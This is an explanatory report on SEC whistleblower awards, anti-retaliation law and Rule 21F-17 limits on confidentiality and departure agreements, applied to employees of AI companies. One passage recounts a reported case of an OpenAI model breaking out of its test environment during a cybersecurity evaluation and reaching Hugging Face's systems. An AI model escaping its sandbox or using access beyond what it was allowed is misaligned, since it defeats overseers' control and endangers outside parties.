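# SEC whistleblower protections and nondisclosure agreements at AI companies

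## What protects people who report a company to the SEC, and why does it matter at AI companies?

US securities law offers money and legal protection to people who report possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that enforces the law on the sale of shares and other investments. A researcher leaving a privately owned AI company might need that protection on the last day of work. Suppose the company paid the researcher partly in shares, now worth several years' salary, and won't confirm that the researcher can keep them until the researcher signs a contract. The contract requires the researcher to keep the company's information secret and never criticise the company. The researcher knows that executives told investors a new model had passed a safety test that it had failed. Signing seems to require silence about the test, but the researcher may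 lose the shares by refusing.

Federal law leaves the researcher freer than the contract suggests, though mainly to tell the government about wrongs done to investors.

### Whom the SEC protects

Congress created the SEC in 1934, after the stock market crash of 1929. The SEC describes its role as protecting investors, keeping markets fair and orderly, and helping businesses raise capital. Securities laws require companies that ask the public for money to tell the truth about their business and the risks of investing in it. A product that endangers the public is a matter for the SEC only when the company misleads investors about the danger or breaks another securities rule in dealing with it.

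A listed company, meaning here one that has registered its securities with the SEC or must file regular reports with it, must regularly disclose information to the public. A private company has to disclose far less, but it is still subject to the law against fraud because the SEC regulates every offer and sale of securities, even one to a single venture capital fund. Nisli (2026), writing on prosecutions over false claims about AI, names the main antifraud provisions: section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, and the SEC's Rule 10b-5. They prohibit misstatements and omissions in connection with the offer or sale of securities, and they apply to both public and private issuers. The misstatement must be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have thought it important.

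The SEC can charge private companies with fraud. The best-known example is Theranos, a blood-testing start-up that raised more than $700 million. When the agency announced its charges in *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018), its enforcement co-director Steven Peikin said there was "no exemption from the anti-fraud provisions" for a company merely because it was non-public. Although patients had a stake in whether the blood analyser worked, the SEC accused Theranos of deceiving its investors, and the settlement with its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, aimed to repair the harm to shareholders.

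AI start-ups have since faced the same kind of charge. In *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), the SEC accused the founder of Nate, a private shopping-app company, of raising over $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers were entering many of the orders by hand. In *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the agency reported an August 2026 settlement with a much smaller company over revenue projections and claims about customer interest that it said had no reasonable basis. The defendants did not admit the allegations. These cases show that a private AI company can commit securities fraud. They are weaker evidence that the SEC would act against a company for concealing a danger, since each concerned whether the product or the business was as good as investors had been told.

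### Money, contracts and retaliation

An SEC whistleblower is a person who gives the agency information about a possible securities violation in the way its rules require. Whistleblowers may benefit from three separate provisions, and can qualify for one but not another.

Section 21F of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added through section 922 of the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, requires the SEC to pay awards to people who voluntarily provide original information that leads to a successful SEC action with monetary sanctions above $1 million (a covered action). The award is 10 to 30 per cent of the money the SEC collects, split if more than one person qualifies.

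SEC Rule 21F-17 (*Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*) bars anyone from acting to stop a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Only the SEC can bring a case under this rule, according to the agency's *Whistleblower Protections* (2024), so a person who has signed an unlawful agreement can send it to the agency but cannot sue over it.

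Two federal laws ban retaliation. Section 21F forbids an employer to fire, demote, threaten or otherwise punish an employee for reporting to the SEC, but only if the employee reported in writing before the punishment. An employee who wins in court can get the job back with double the lost pay. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies, and some of their contractors, who report fraud to a federal agency, Congress or their own supervisor.

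An investor who signed a gag clause to get money back from a company has no job to lose, so a ban on workplace retaliation doesn't help, but Rule 21F-17 applies because it protects any individual. An employee of a private company who tells only a manager about a fraud and loses their job the next day is probably not protected by either retaliation provision, but can still go to the SEC afterwards and may earn an award. A company can also break Rule 21F-17 before anyone has reported anything, because, in the view of SEC staff, an attempt to impede a report may be a violation even when it fails.

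These protections depend on a possible violation of federal securities law. When the SEC (2011) adopted its whistleblower rules, some commenters wanted to limit the term "whistleblower" to people with evidence of a "probable" or "likely" violation. The agency chose "possible", explaining that the information need only have a plausible connection, on its face, to some securities violation that has happened, is happening or is about to happen. It also declined to require that the violation be material, because it preferred to receive the information and judge its weight itself. To be protected from retaliation, an employee must also reasonably believe that the information points to a possible violation. The belief must be genuine and one that a colleague in a similar position might reasonably share.

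The researcher who knows about the failed safety test can easily meet that requirement, since executives lied about the test to investors. A colleague who thinks the same model is dangerous, but knows of no false statement to investors or other breach of securities law, would have serious difficulty meeting it. A violation of state or foreign law alone would not be enough either. A campaign group or trade union cannot become an SEC whistleblower in its own name, because the statute refers to individuals.

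### The contracts, and why equity gives them force

A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which a person promises to keep a company's information confidential. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, notes in *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026) that NDAs can cover trade secrets, procedures and other internal matters, and that businesses have legitimate reasons to want them. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company. GAO uses "NDA" for both, but different conduct breaks each. An engineer who tells a friend about an unreleased model breaks an NDA, even if everything she says is praise. An engineer who writes that the company's managers are reckless, based only on newspaper reports, reveals no secret but may still break a non-disparagement clause.

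Employees usually sign an NDA when they join, before they know anything they might want to report. When they leave, the company may ask them to sign a departure agreement, also called a separation agreement, often in exchange for severance pay or to keep their equity. This agreement may repeat the duty of confidentiality and add a non-disparagement clause. By then, employees know a good deal about the company, and they could lose the pay or equity if they refuse to sign.

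Employees at a fast-growing private company often stand to lose equity, a share in the company's value that they receive as part of their pay and earn in stages. The part already earned is called vested equity. Equity can become worth far more than an employee's salary. A grant worth $100,000 when investors value the company at $5 billion is worth $2 million at a valuation of $100 billion if the company issues no new shares, though it normally issues some, which makes the gain smaller. By comparison, a few months of severance pay would be a modest incentive to sign.

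Employees of a listed company can generally sell vested shares on the stock market, but those at a private company may have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which buyers offer to purchase shares at a set price. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that at many leading AI laboratories equity is a large part of pay and the company controls these sales. A former employee can therefore own shares outright and still depend on the company's goodwill to sell them. This pressure is strongest at private companies whose value has risen fast. It does not affect everyone in the industry, since some AI developers belong to listed companies.

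A contract can keep people quiet even if no court would enforce it. Most of the specialists GAO interviewed said that overly restrictive or unclear NDAs deter reports because the employees who signed them do not know that a court would probably refuse to enforce them. Some also mentioned the fear of a costly legal fight, and two said that lawyers' fees can deter people from even asking what their contract allows. GAO did not measure how many reports NDAs had prevented. It collected the views of six organisations chosen for their experience of making, receiving or advising on disclosures, so its evidence is somewhat weaker than Sayidali and colleagues suggest when they cite it as a finding that NDAs chill reporting. The mechanism is still plausible, and prevented reports would be hard to count because people who stay silent leave little trace.

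### Why so much depends on insiders

An AI developer tests its models before release and is often the first to know what a model can do, where its safeguards failed and what went wrong in use. Within the limits of the law, it decides which of these findings to publish. Unlike an employee who ran the tests, an outsider reading the published version has little way to tell what is missing.

Other ways to get the same information are limited. The Freedom of Information Act lets people request records from federal agencies, but not from companies. A developer's test results and incident logs are therefore out of reach unless an agency has obtained them, and even then the Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Outside researchers can test a model themselves, but Sayidali and colleagues observe that the company controls their access and can withdraw it through its terms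 of service. Investors can ask questions before investing, but what they learn usually stays between them and the company.

The same article gives the example of an OpenAI model that, during a cybersecurity evaluation, broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the article, it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who saw the risk beforehand and warned a government body. Its three authors all work on AI policy and are arguing for a reform, and one of them, Karl Koch, runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. Their description of the gap nevertheless agrees with that of GAO, which notes that whistleblower laws generally protect reports to government authorities, not to the press or the public, and cover only certain industries or certain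 kinds of disclosure.

Reporting to the SEC also differs from going public, because Congress required the agency to withhold information that could reveal a whistleblower's identity and exempted that information from the Freedom of Information Act. The SEC may share it in confidence with the Attorney General and other regulators. The public may learn the substance of a tip only if the agency brings a case and describes the facts in its complaint, which can take years and may never happen.

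### Dates

- **2002:** After the collapse of the energy company Enron, Congress passes the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, including section 806 on retaliation.
- **2010:** After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act adds Section 21F to the Securities Exchange Act.
- **2011:** The SEC's whistleblower rules take effect on August 12, Rule 21F-17 among them.
- **2015:** On April 1 the SEC announces a case against the contractor KBR, the earliest on its published list of actions over impeding reports.
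- **2021:** Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, files complaints with the SEC that draw on the company's internal documents.
- **2024:** The SEC receives a complaint about OpenAI's departure agreements. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish an open letter objecting to broad confidentiality agreements.
- **2026:** GAO publishes its report on whistleblower protections in March. In June, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons propose protections for AI employees as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

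## How do SEC whistleblower awards work, and do they bring in better information?

A researcher who knows that executives lied to investors about a failed safety test can report it to the SEC now, but any award would probably take years. The researcher has to submit the tip in the right form before officials ask about the matter. SEC staff then have to use it in a case that ends in sanctions above $1 million, and the company has to pay. Most claimants fail at one of these steps. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the agency granted awards to 48 people and refused 275, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

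### From the tip to the payment

A whistleblower starts by filling out Form TCR (Tip, Complaint or Referral), describing what happened, who was involved and how they know, and signs it under penalty of perjury. Whistleblowers can file anonymously and still qualify for an award, but only through a lawyer. The lawyer checks the client's identity, keeps the signed form and submits the tip in the lawyer's own name. The client must identify themselves to the SEC before it pays an award.

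By law, the SEC can pay awards only for information that a person provides "voluntarily", which the SEC interprets to mean before it has asked that person or their lawyer about the subject. The information must also come before any such question in an investigation by Congress, another federal authority, a state attorney general or securities regulator, or an industry self-regulator. An answer given after any of these questions does not count as voluntary, even if the person was free to refuse.

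A man known as John Doe lost an award this way. He took evidence of a large company's misconduct to the press, and the SEC opened an investigation after its staff read the news reports. A congressional committee wrote to him within days, and SEC staff contacted him in the following months. He gave interviews to both but did not submit Form TCR until more than eleven months after the SEC first contacted him. The SEC refused to pay him, though it did not dispute that his information was original and had led to a successful case. Courthouse News reported that two other people received $12 million over the same investigation.

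In *John Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the SEC's reading of "voluntarily". The judges noted that Doe could have told the press and the SEC at the same time. But they also found that the SEC had denied his exemption request in a footnote, without discussing earlier cases in which it had waived the requirement. They ordered the agency to reconsider, so Doe may still receive an award. In August 2026 he asked for more time to take the ruling to the Supreme Court.

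*The Importance of NWC's Amicus Brief in Doe v. SEC*, from the National Whistleblower Center, a campaign group, defends people who go to the press before the SEC. It argues that the government began investigating Enron only after newspapers had exposed the fraud. This is a good reason not to punish someone for talking to a journalist, but a weaker reason to excuse them from also sending the SEC its form. An AI employee who gives a reporter the results of a failed safety test keeps the chance of an award by filing with the SEC on the same day.

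Information must also be "original", meaning that it comes from the sender's own knowledge or analysis and the SEC does not already have it from someone else. An employee who ran the failed test has first-hand knowledge. An outsider can qualify through analysis, such as working out from public documents something the documents do not openly disclose. Someone who forwards a newspaper article gets no award unless they were a source for it.

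Many employees would rather complain inside the company first, and the SEC's rules allow for this. An employee who does so has 120 days to send the agency the same information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the employee can then also get credit for what the company itself hands over in response to the complaint. A woman known as Jane Doe at first complained only to her employer, which passed the allegations to the government. She wrote to the SEC only after it had investigated and recovered a penalty. The SEC refused her an award, and the D.C. Circuit let the refusal stand in *Jane Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026). She argued that she had not known she had to contact the SEC directly, but the court could not consider the argument because she had never raised it with the agency.

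After someone files a tip, SEC staff decide whether to investigate and generally do not report their progress. A tip can earn an award only if it prompted them to open or widen an investigation, or contributed significantly to one already under way. Even a correct tip earns nothing if the enforcement staff never received it or did not use it.

When a case ends in sanctions above $1 million, the SEC posts a notice of covered action on its website. Anyone who thinks their tip led to the case then has 90 days to apply for an award. Staff review the claims and recommend an award or a refusal in a preliminary determination, which claimants can contest before the SEC issues its final order. Claimants who are refused an award can appeal to a federal court, but those who receive one cannot appeal its size, because the statute lets the SEC choose any percentage within the permitted range.

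The SEC pays awards from its Investor Protection Fund, which it finances with sanctions paid by violators. The fund held about $318 million at the end of September 2025, roughly five times what the agency had awarded that year, so a shortage of money does not explain that year's small award total.

### What a $20 million case is worth

Suppose the SEC collects $20 million from the researcher's company. The award would be between $2 million and $6 million, before the lawyer's fee.

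The $1 million threshold depends on the sanctions ordered, but the percentage applies only to money collected. If the company ran out of cash after paying $3 million of the $20 million, the award would fall to between $300,000 and $900,000. The SEC describes a 2025 case in which a person identified key witnesses and documents and saved the staff a good deal of time. The agency granted an award but paid nothing because it had not collected any money. Anyone reporting a start-up that has spent its investors' money faces the same risk. When criminal prosecutors or certain other authorities bring a successful action based on the same information, the SEC can also pay a share of what they collect.

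Since December 2020, the SEC has presumed that a claimant should get the full 30 per cent when it does not expect the maximum award to exceed $5 million and nothing in the claimant's conduct counts against them. It can still pay less if the claimant gave only limited help. Because of the cut-off, the claimant can get less when the SEC collects more. If the SEC collects $16 million, the presumed award is $4.8 million. If it collects $20 million, the maximum award is $6 million, so the presumption does not apply and the claimant could get as little as $2 million.

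Above that threshold, the SEC weighs the claimant's contribution, and the significance of the information often matters most. Continuing help, such as explaining complicated transactions or pointing staff to the right documents, can raise the share. So can reporting harm that is still going on, or also reporting through the company's own compliance system. The share falls if the person took part in the misconduct, interfered with the company's internal reporting or waited unreasonably long to report. In 2025 the SEC reduced eight awards for delay, four because the whistleblower had joined in the misconduct or profited from it, and none for interference.

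Those two reductions are a particular problem at AI companies because of employee equity. An employee might know that executives have misled investors, sell shares in a tender offer at a price the lie helped to set, and report afterwards. The SEC could reduce the award for both the delay and the profit, and the sale itself could also create legal trouble for the employee.

### People whose job is to catch fraud

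Lawyers, independent auditors and compliance staff are among the people most likely to know about a fraud, but they usually cannot collect an award for reporting it. When the SEC (2010) proposed the rules, it worried that money would tempt them to use what they learned on the job to seek awards for themselves. Companies might then stop confiding in the people who help them follow the law.

The current rule, as published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), restricts awards for lawyers whose tips would breach their duties to a client, and for employees whose main duties involve compliance or internal audit. An officer or director cannot normally rely on allegations from someone else, or on what they learned through the company's system for handling possible violations. A director who saw the fraud first-hand is in a better position to claim an award.

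Compliance staff, internal auditors, officers and directors can regain eligibility, for example if they reasonably believe the SEC needs the information to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. They can also regain it once 120 days have passed since they raised the matter with the right people inside the company. Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, describes a claimant who received the full 30 per cent through an exception to one of the programme's exclusions, after promptly alerting the SEC to an ongoing investment scheme.

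The wording of the limits doesn't cover a researcher who tests AI models, since testing a product is neither compliance work nor an audit. It is less clear whether it covers an employee whose main task is to check that each release follows the company's safety policy, because that is a kind of compliance work but doesn't concern securities law. The limits affect only the award, so a compliance officer can still report to the SEC.

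### When the contract is the only evidence

The $1 million threshold is a serious obstacle for someone whose only evidence is an unlawful confidentiality agreement. KBR paid $130,000 in the SEC's 2015 case over such an agreement, so a person who had prompted the case would have received no award. A few penalties have been far larger, such as the $18 million that J.P. Morgan Securities paid in 2024, but many are below $1 million.

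The same contract is more likely to lead to an award as part of a larger case, because the SEC counts all the sanctions in an action towards the threshold and can add together separate actions that arise from the same facts. The researcher who reports both the gag clause and the lie about the safety test therefore has a much better chance of an award than a colleague who reports only the contract.

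### What the programme has paid

The table gives the totals for the last four fiscal years, which run from October to September. The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from Wang (2026), *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*. The 2026 figures come from Smoak (2026), *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, a law firm's summary of the report the SEC published on November 16.

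| Fiscal year | Total awarded | Individual awards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

A few very large awards drive these totals. One person received nearly $279 million in 2023, almost half of the money awarded that year. The decline since then is still large. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) ranked 2024 as the third-highest year in the programme's history, and the total fell by three-quarters the next year.

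The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first three months of the 2026 fiscal year, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. It was only the second time since 2016 that a fiscal year had opened without an award. In February, Jacobin's *Trump's SEC Is Moving to Silence Investor Whistleblowers* (2026) prematurely described the programme as "effectively silenced". By August 10 the SEC had awarded more than $88 million, and if the two counts are comparable, it awarded about $70 million more in the last seven weeks of the year.

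Wang's headline about a historic low in average award size is also wrong. Even on the August figures, the mean award was above $3 million, more than twice the 2025 mean. The article makes a better point about how unevenly the SEC distributed the money. Three people received $77 million of the $88 million, while 14 received less than $500,000 each. An AI researcher with several million dollars in equity could reasonably conclude that the likely award would not cover what they stood to lose.

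Future awards also depend on how many cases the SEC brings and how much money it recovers. In *SEC Announces Enforcement Annual Results for Fiscal Year 2026*, the SEC (2026) reported 348 enforcement actions. Of these, 113 were follow-on proceedings to bar or suspend people after an earlier conviction or court order, leaving 235 standalone cases. According to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*, the number of actions fell 22 per cent from the year before.

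The amount of money the SEC obtained through orders fell further, to $1.095 billion in 2026. That includes $235 million that a court treated as already satisfied in a separate case, without which the total is $860 million. For 2025, the law firm Orrick (2026) gives about $2.7 billion after similar exclusions, which also leave out the judgments in one very old Ponzi scheme case. On this measure, the total fell by about two-thirds in a year.

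If whistleblowers had prompted every SEC case in 2026, each had earned the full 30 per cent, and the SEC had collected all $860 million, the awards would total $258 million, about what the agency granted in 2024. Actual awards from these cases will be much lower, because many cases begin without a whistleblower and many defendants do not pay in full. The drop will take time to appear, because most awards in any given year are for tips in older cases.

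SEC leaders reject case counts and dollar totals as the measure of their success. They also see the past year as a starting point and want staff to open more cases that fit their priorities, according to *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale. If they succeed, the pool of cases could grow again, but for now a person with a good tip has less reason to expect it to lead to a large case.

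### Does paying for tips work?

Congress set up the programme because it believed that paying insiders works better than other kinds of oversight. Economists and accounting researchers have tested parts of that belief, though often by studying other laws that reward whistleblowers.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees did so in about 17 per cent of cases, more often than either auditors or the SEC. The paper tested whether money mattered by comparing health care with other industries. The government pays many health care bills, so employees there can often sue under the False Claims Act, which gives them a share of what the government recovers from a fraud against it. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care,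 against 14 per cent elsewhere. Whistleblowers had good reason to want compensation, since 82 per cent of the employees who could be identified said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

Rewards may not explain the whole gap between health care and other industries. Billing records, for example, may also make health care fraud easier for an ordinary employee to spot and prove. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, offers stronger evidence of cause and effect. It uses appeals court rulings that changed the financial incentives for False Claims Act whistleblowers in some parts of the United States but not others. Where the incentives grew, people filed more lawsuits. The government also investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the suits, and a larger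 share ended in settlements. If money had mainly attracted weak claims, those shares should have fallen. This is the best evidence that rewards can bring in more tips without lowering their quality.

In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), Andrew Call and colleagues matched government records of employees' allegations to enforcement actions over false financial statements. Cases with a whistleblower started sooner and ended in higher penalties and longer prison sentences. Insiders' evidence may have produced those results, but employees may also be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would attract heavy penalties anyway.

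An award programme could also deter fraud. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee tested this in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). Before 2010 some states already had their own reward laws, and a company could face a claim under them if those states' pension funds held its shares. The new SEC awards therefore made less difference to such companies than to others. Comparing the two groups before and after Dodd-Frank, Berger and Lee estimated that the awards cut the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12 to 22 per cent among the newly exposed companies. This estimate assumes that fraud rates in the two groups would otherwise have moved together. Researchers also cannot directly count undiscovered frauds, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

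Together these studies are fairly strong evidence that rewards help expose and deter financial fraud, but they are much weaker evidence about AI companies. They covered false accounts and false claims on public money, which an investigator can check against financial records. Determining whether executives misdescribed a model's safety may require a technical judgement about what a test result meant. The studies also do not show how large an award must be to persuade someone to report when their equity is worth more than the award.

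### Objections to the programme

The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has argued that the programme creates "perverse incentives", Jacobin reported. Critics of reward programmes commonly fear that an employee will let a fraud grow because a bigger penalty means a bigger award, or will bypass managers who could have stopped it. The SEC's rules address both fears by cutting awards for unreasonable delay and giving credit for internal reports. They may not fully remove the temptation to wait, since a claimant can still receive a larger award if the penalty grows faster than the award percentage falls.

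Another complaint is that paying for tips attracts junk. The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in 2025, and two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. The same two had sent over 14,000 the year before. The total is therefore a poor guide to how much useful information comes in, though staff can easily recognise this kind of junk. The agency can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five in 2025. Of all the tips that year, 11 per cent concerned corporate disclosures and financial statements and 27 per cent concerned fraud in offering investments, the two categories most likely to cover a false claim about an AI model.

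The programme's delays are harder to defend, and the National Whistleblower Center runs a campaign against them, calling them "crippling". Some of the waiting is unavoidable because no award can come before the case ends, but the review of claims adds to it. The SEC says frivolous claims slow the review of good ones, and in 2025 it used a shorter procedure to issue 198 preliminary decisions. Staff also don't have to argue over the exact share in smaller cases, because of the presumption of 30 per cent. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, wants to adopt a similar rule for that reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFTC Seeks Faster Tipster Payouts for Awards Below $5 Million* (2026). About 82 per cent of the CFTC's awards so far have been $5 million or less.

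Faster decisions do not satisfy critics who think the SEC refuses too many claims. Stephen Kohn, who chairs the National Whistleblower Center and argued John Doe's case in court, told Wang that small awards and "overly technical denials" defeat the purpose of the programme. But Sean McKessy, the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office, found reason for "cautious optimism" in Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026). Both work for firms that represent whistleblowers, so neither is neutral. The two Doe cases partly support Kohn. The SEC had brought a successful case in each, but the claimants lost because of when and to whom they had reported. But a deadline does give people who know about it a reason to come forward early.

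McKessy's move from the agency to a whistleblower firm fits a wider pattern described in *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023). The law professor Alexander Platt used records released under the Freedom of Information Act to argue that a small group of well-connected lawyers, some of them former SEC officials, won an outsized share of the awards. These lawyers may choose strong cases and present them well, which would save the staff time. Or the staff may pay more attention to tips from lawyers they know, in which case an AI employee who files alone may have a worse chance with the same evidence.

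Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, because the SEC hides much of the record to protect whistleblowers' identities. The public version of the SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claims* (2026), issued in June, blacks out the name of the case and the percentage awarded. An employee on a small AI team has good reason to want that secrecy, since even a description of the tip could identify who sent it. But the secrecy also leaves other employees with few examples to help them judge what their own information might be worth.

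## What does Rule 21F-17 forbid in confidentiality and departure agreements?

Rule 21F-17 forbids companies and anyone else from using NDAs or non-disparagement clauses to keep a person from talking to SEC staff about a possible securities violation. This matters because most people who could send the SEC a useful tip have already signed a confidentiality agreement. The rule does not ban these agreements, and an AI company can still use them to protect its model weights, research plans and customer lists.

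### What the words of the rule cover

The rule begins with "No person", so it binds founders, investors and brokers as well as employers. Collector's Coffee, a private company, and its founder, Mykalai Kontilai, had investors promise not to approach government agencies about the company, in a 2015 share purchase agreement and again in a 2017 settlement. They then sued an investor who had spoken to the SEC, and told other investors about the lawsuit. They argued that the rule did not apply because none of the investors had ever worked for them. In *SEC v. Collector's Coffee Inc*, the federal judge Victor Marrero (2021) disagreed and held both the company and Kontilai liable.

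The rule's ban on "any action to impede" covers more than contracts. SEC staff warn that codes of conduct, compliance manuals and training materials can also violate it. They also cite a company president who, during an SEC investigation, threatened to fire employees who spoke to the agency.

The scope of the word "impede" is less clear. An employee of NS8, a private fraud-detection company, told its co-founder David Hansen that the company was overstating its number of paying customers. According to Cooley PubCo (2022), the SEC alleged that Hansen then acted to limit the employee's access to the company's computer systems, and fined him $97,000. SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce (2022) dissented in *Statement in the Matter of David Hansen*. She pointed out that, by the SEC's own account, the chief executive had cut the employee's access. Hansen had opened the employee's work computer and left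 it, with the password, in the chief executive's office. The employee had already sent the SEC a tip, but the order did not say that Hansen knew about it. Peirce argued that losing access to data may change what a person can tell the SEC but does not prevent them from communicating with the agency.

This matters to AI companies because they have good reasons to restrict access to sensitive systems. The NS8 employee had threatened to take his allegations to customers and investors. An AI company that heard a similar threat might reasonably cut off the employee's access to its evaluation logs. I think Peirce has the stronger argument on the facts she describes. A manager who cuts access because a researcher is gathering evidence for the SEC would be in a much weaker position, and Peirce accepted that the case might have looked different if Hansen had known about the tip.

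The rule protects people who communicate "directly with the Commission staff", so they don't have to go through a manager or the company's lawyers. Many SEC investigators are lawyers, and lawyers' ethics rules generally stop them from speaking to another lawyer's client without that lawyer's consent. The rule's second paragraph, in the eCFR, therefore lets them speak to a director, officer or employee who contacted the agency first, without asking the company's counsel.

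The rule has one exception, which lets agreements protect privileged communications between lawyer and client, and information a lawyer learns while representing a client. A company can therefore hold its in-house counsel to secrecy about the legal advice it received on a failed safety test. Merely copying a lawyer into an email doesn't bring the test results themselves under the exception, because privilege protects the communication and not the underlying facts. Even then, SEC rules allow lawyers who practise before the agency to reveal a client's confidences in some cases, for example to prevent a serious violation that would do substantial financial harm to investors.

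### Nobody has to have been silenced

In its first case under the rule, the SEC penalised the contractor KBR for the wording of a clause alone. The SEC said it knew of no employee whom KBR had stopped from speaking to the agency, and no occasion on which KBR had enforced the clause. In KBR's response, its chief executive made the same point, saying "we have never done so". In 2026 the SEC also penalised the shoe retailer Foot Locker for wording alone, again acknowledging that it knew of no such instances.

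The SEC can act against a clause without producing someone the clause silenced, even if the company copied standard language and forgot about it. That may seem harsh, but if the SEC needed such a person, it could act only after that person broke the silence. Companies would then face the least risk from the clauses that were most effective at keeping people quiet.

### Clauses that require permission or notice

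Before interviews in KBR's internal investigations, witnesses signed a form saying that they would not discuss the interview or its subject without approval from the company's law department, and that they could lose their jobs if they did. The form's stated purpose, to protect the integrity of the review, was legitimate. But some of these reviews dealt with possible securities fraud, so an employee who had seen fraud needed the company's approval to report it. The SEC's order *In the Matter of KBR, Inc.* (2015) notes that KBR was using the form before the rule existed.

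Besides paying the $130,000 penalty, KBR agreed to make reasonable efforts to find the US employees who had signed its confidentiality statement since August 2011 and send them a copy of the order. It also added a carve-out, wording that lets employees report to any federal agency or to Congress without asking the law department or telling the company. In the SEC's *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015), the head of its whistleblower office urged other employers to amend "existing and historical agreements". An AI company that corrected only its template for future departures would not help a researcher who signed the old version two years ago and still believes its restrictions apply.

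Brink's, the cash-transport company, later required employees to get written permission before disclosing company information, with damages of $75,000 for a breach. It paid $400,000 in 2022. An agreement can also violate the rule by requiring employees to notify the company, even if they don't need its permission. The games company Activision Blizzard told departing employees that they were free to report to agencies, but required them to notify the company if an agency contacted them about a complaint. An employee who has to tell the company about a call from the SEC loses much of the confidentiality that the SEC offers. The clause was a small part of a $35 million settlement, which was mainly about how Activision handled complaints of workplace misconduct.

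### Broad confidentiality and non-disparagement

D. E. Shaw, an investment firm, required new employees to keep confidential information from anyone outside the company, with no exception for the SEC. In 2017 it circulated a policy saying that employees could talk to regulators, but it did not change its employment agreements until 2019 or its departure documents until 2023. The firm paid $10 million in September 2023. The 2017 policy did not protect the firm, presumably because a worried employee is more likely to reread a signed contract than an old policy notice.

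The SEC had already punished the broker Guggenheim Securities over conflicting documents. The firm's code of conduct allowed employees to report possible violations to the government, but its compliance manual barred them from contacting a regulator without approval. Under the manual, the stricter policy applied if two conflicted.

A promise not to criticise a company can also break the rule. The technology company NeuStar had departing employees agree not to disparage it, and the clause named the SEC among those they could not complain to. Anyone who broke the promise could lose all but $100 of their severance pay. NeuStar paid $180,000 in 2016. The case is the closest precedent for an AI company that ties equity to a promise not to criticise it, since almost any tip about fraud disparages the company. A clause that doesn't mention regulators is less blatant than NeuStar's, but an employee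 could easily read it as barring complaints to the SEC too.

### Clauses that give up an award

The SEC treats a waiver of whistleblower awards as impeding reports, even when employees remain free to make them. BlueLinx, a distributor of building products, paid $265,000 in August 2016 over severance agreements that let employees complain to agencies but made them give up any money they received as a result. The agreements also required employees to notify the company's lawyers before some disclosures.

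Foot Locker used a similar clause. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), about 148 departing employees, including senior executives and finance or legal staff, signed agreements with an award waiver between July 2020 and June 2024. The company began removing the clause in March 2024, before the SEC contacted it, but missed some templates. It paid a $148,000 penalty. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, observes that the penalty comes to $1,000 per agreement and may point to a more formulaic way of setting penalties.

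Past cases did not follow such a formula. In September 2024 the SEC settled with seven public companies at once over agreements that waived whistleblower awards. Proskauer puts the combined penalties at more than $3 million. They ranged from $19,500 for Smart for Life, a small nutrition company, to nearly $1.4 million for the hospital operator Acadia Healthcare.

Rule 21F-17 also applies to companies that aren't publicly traded. Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company, paid $225,000 for including waivers of whistleblower awards in its separation agreements from 2020 to 2023. The SEC did not accuse it of misleading investors. The law firm Willkie notes that the SEC has applied the rule to private companies that sold securities in private offerings. Most AI start-ups raise money this way.

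### Statements that no complaint exists

Some departure agreements ask employees to confirm that they have not filed a complaint against the company with any agency. CBRE, a property services company, required this statement as a condition of separation pay and paid $375,000 in September 2023. The departure documents of two investment firms, D. E. Shaw and Two Sigma, also contained such a statement. Two Sigma paid $90 million in January 2025, but that case was mainly about its failure to fix known weaknesses in its computer investment models.

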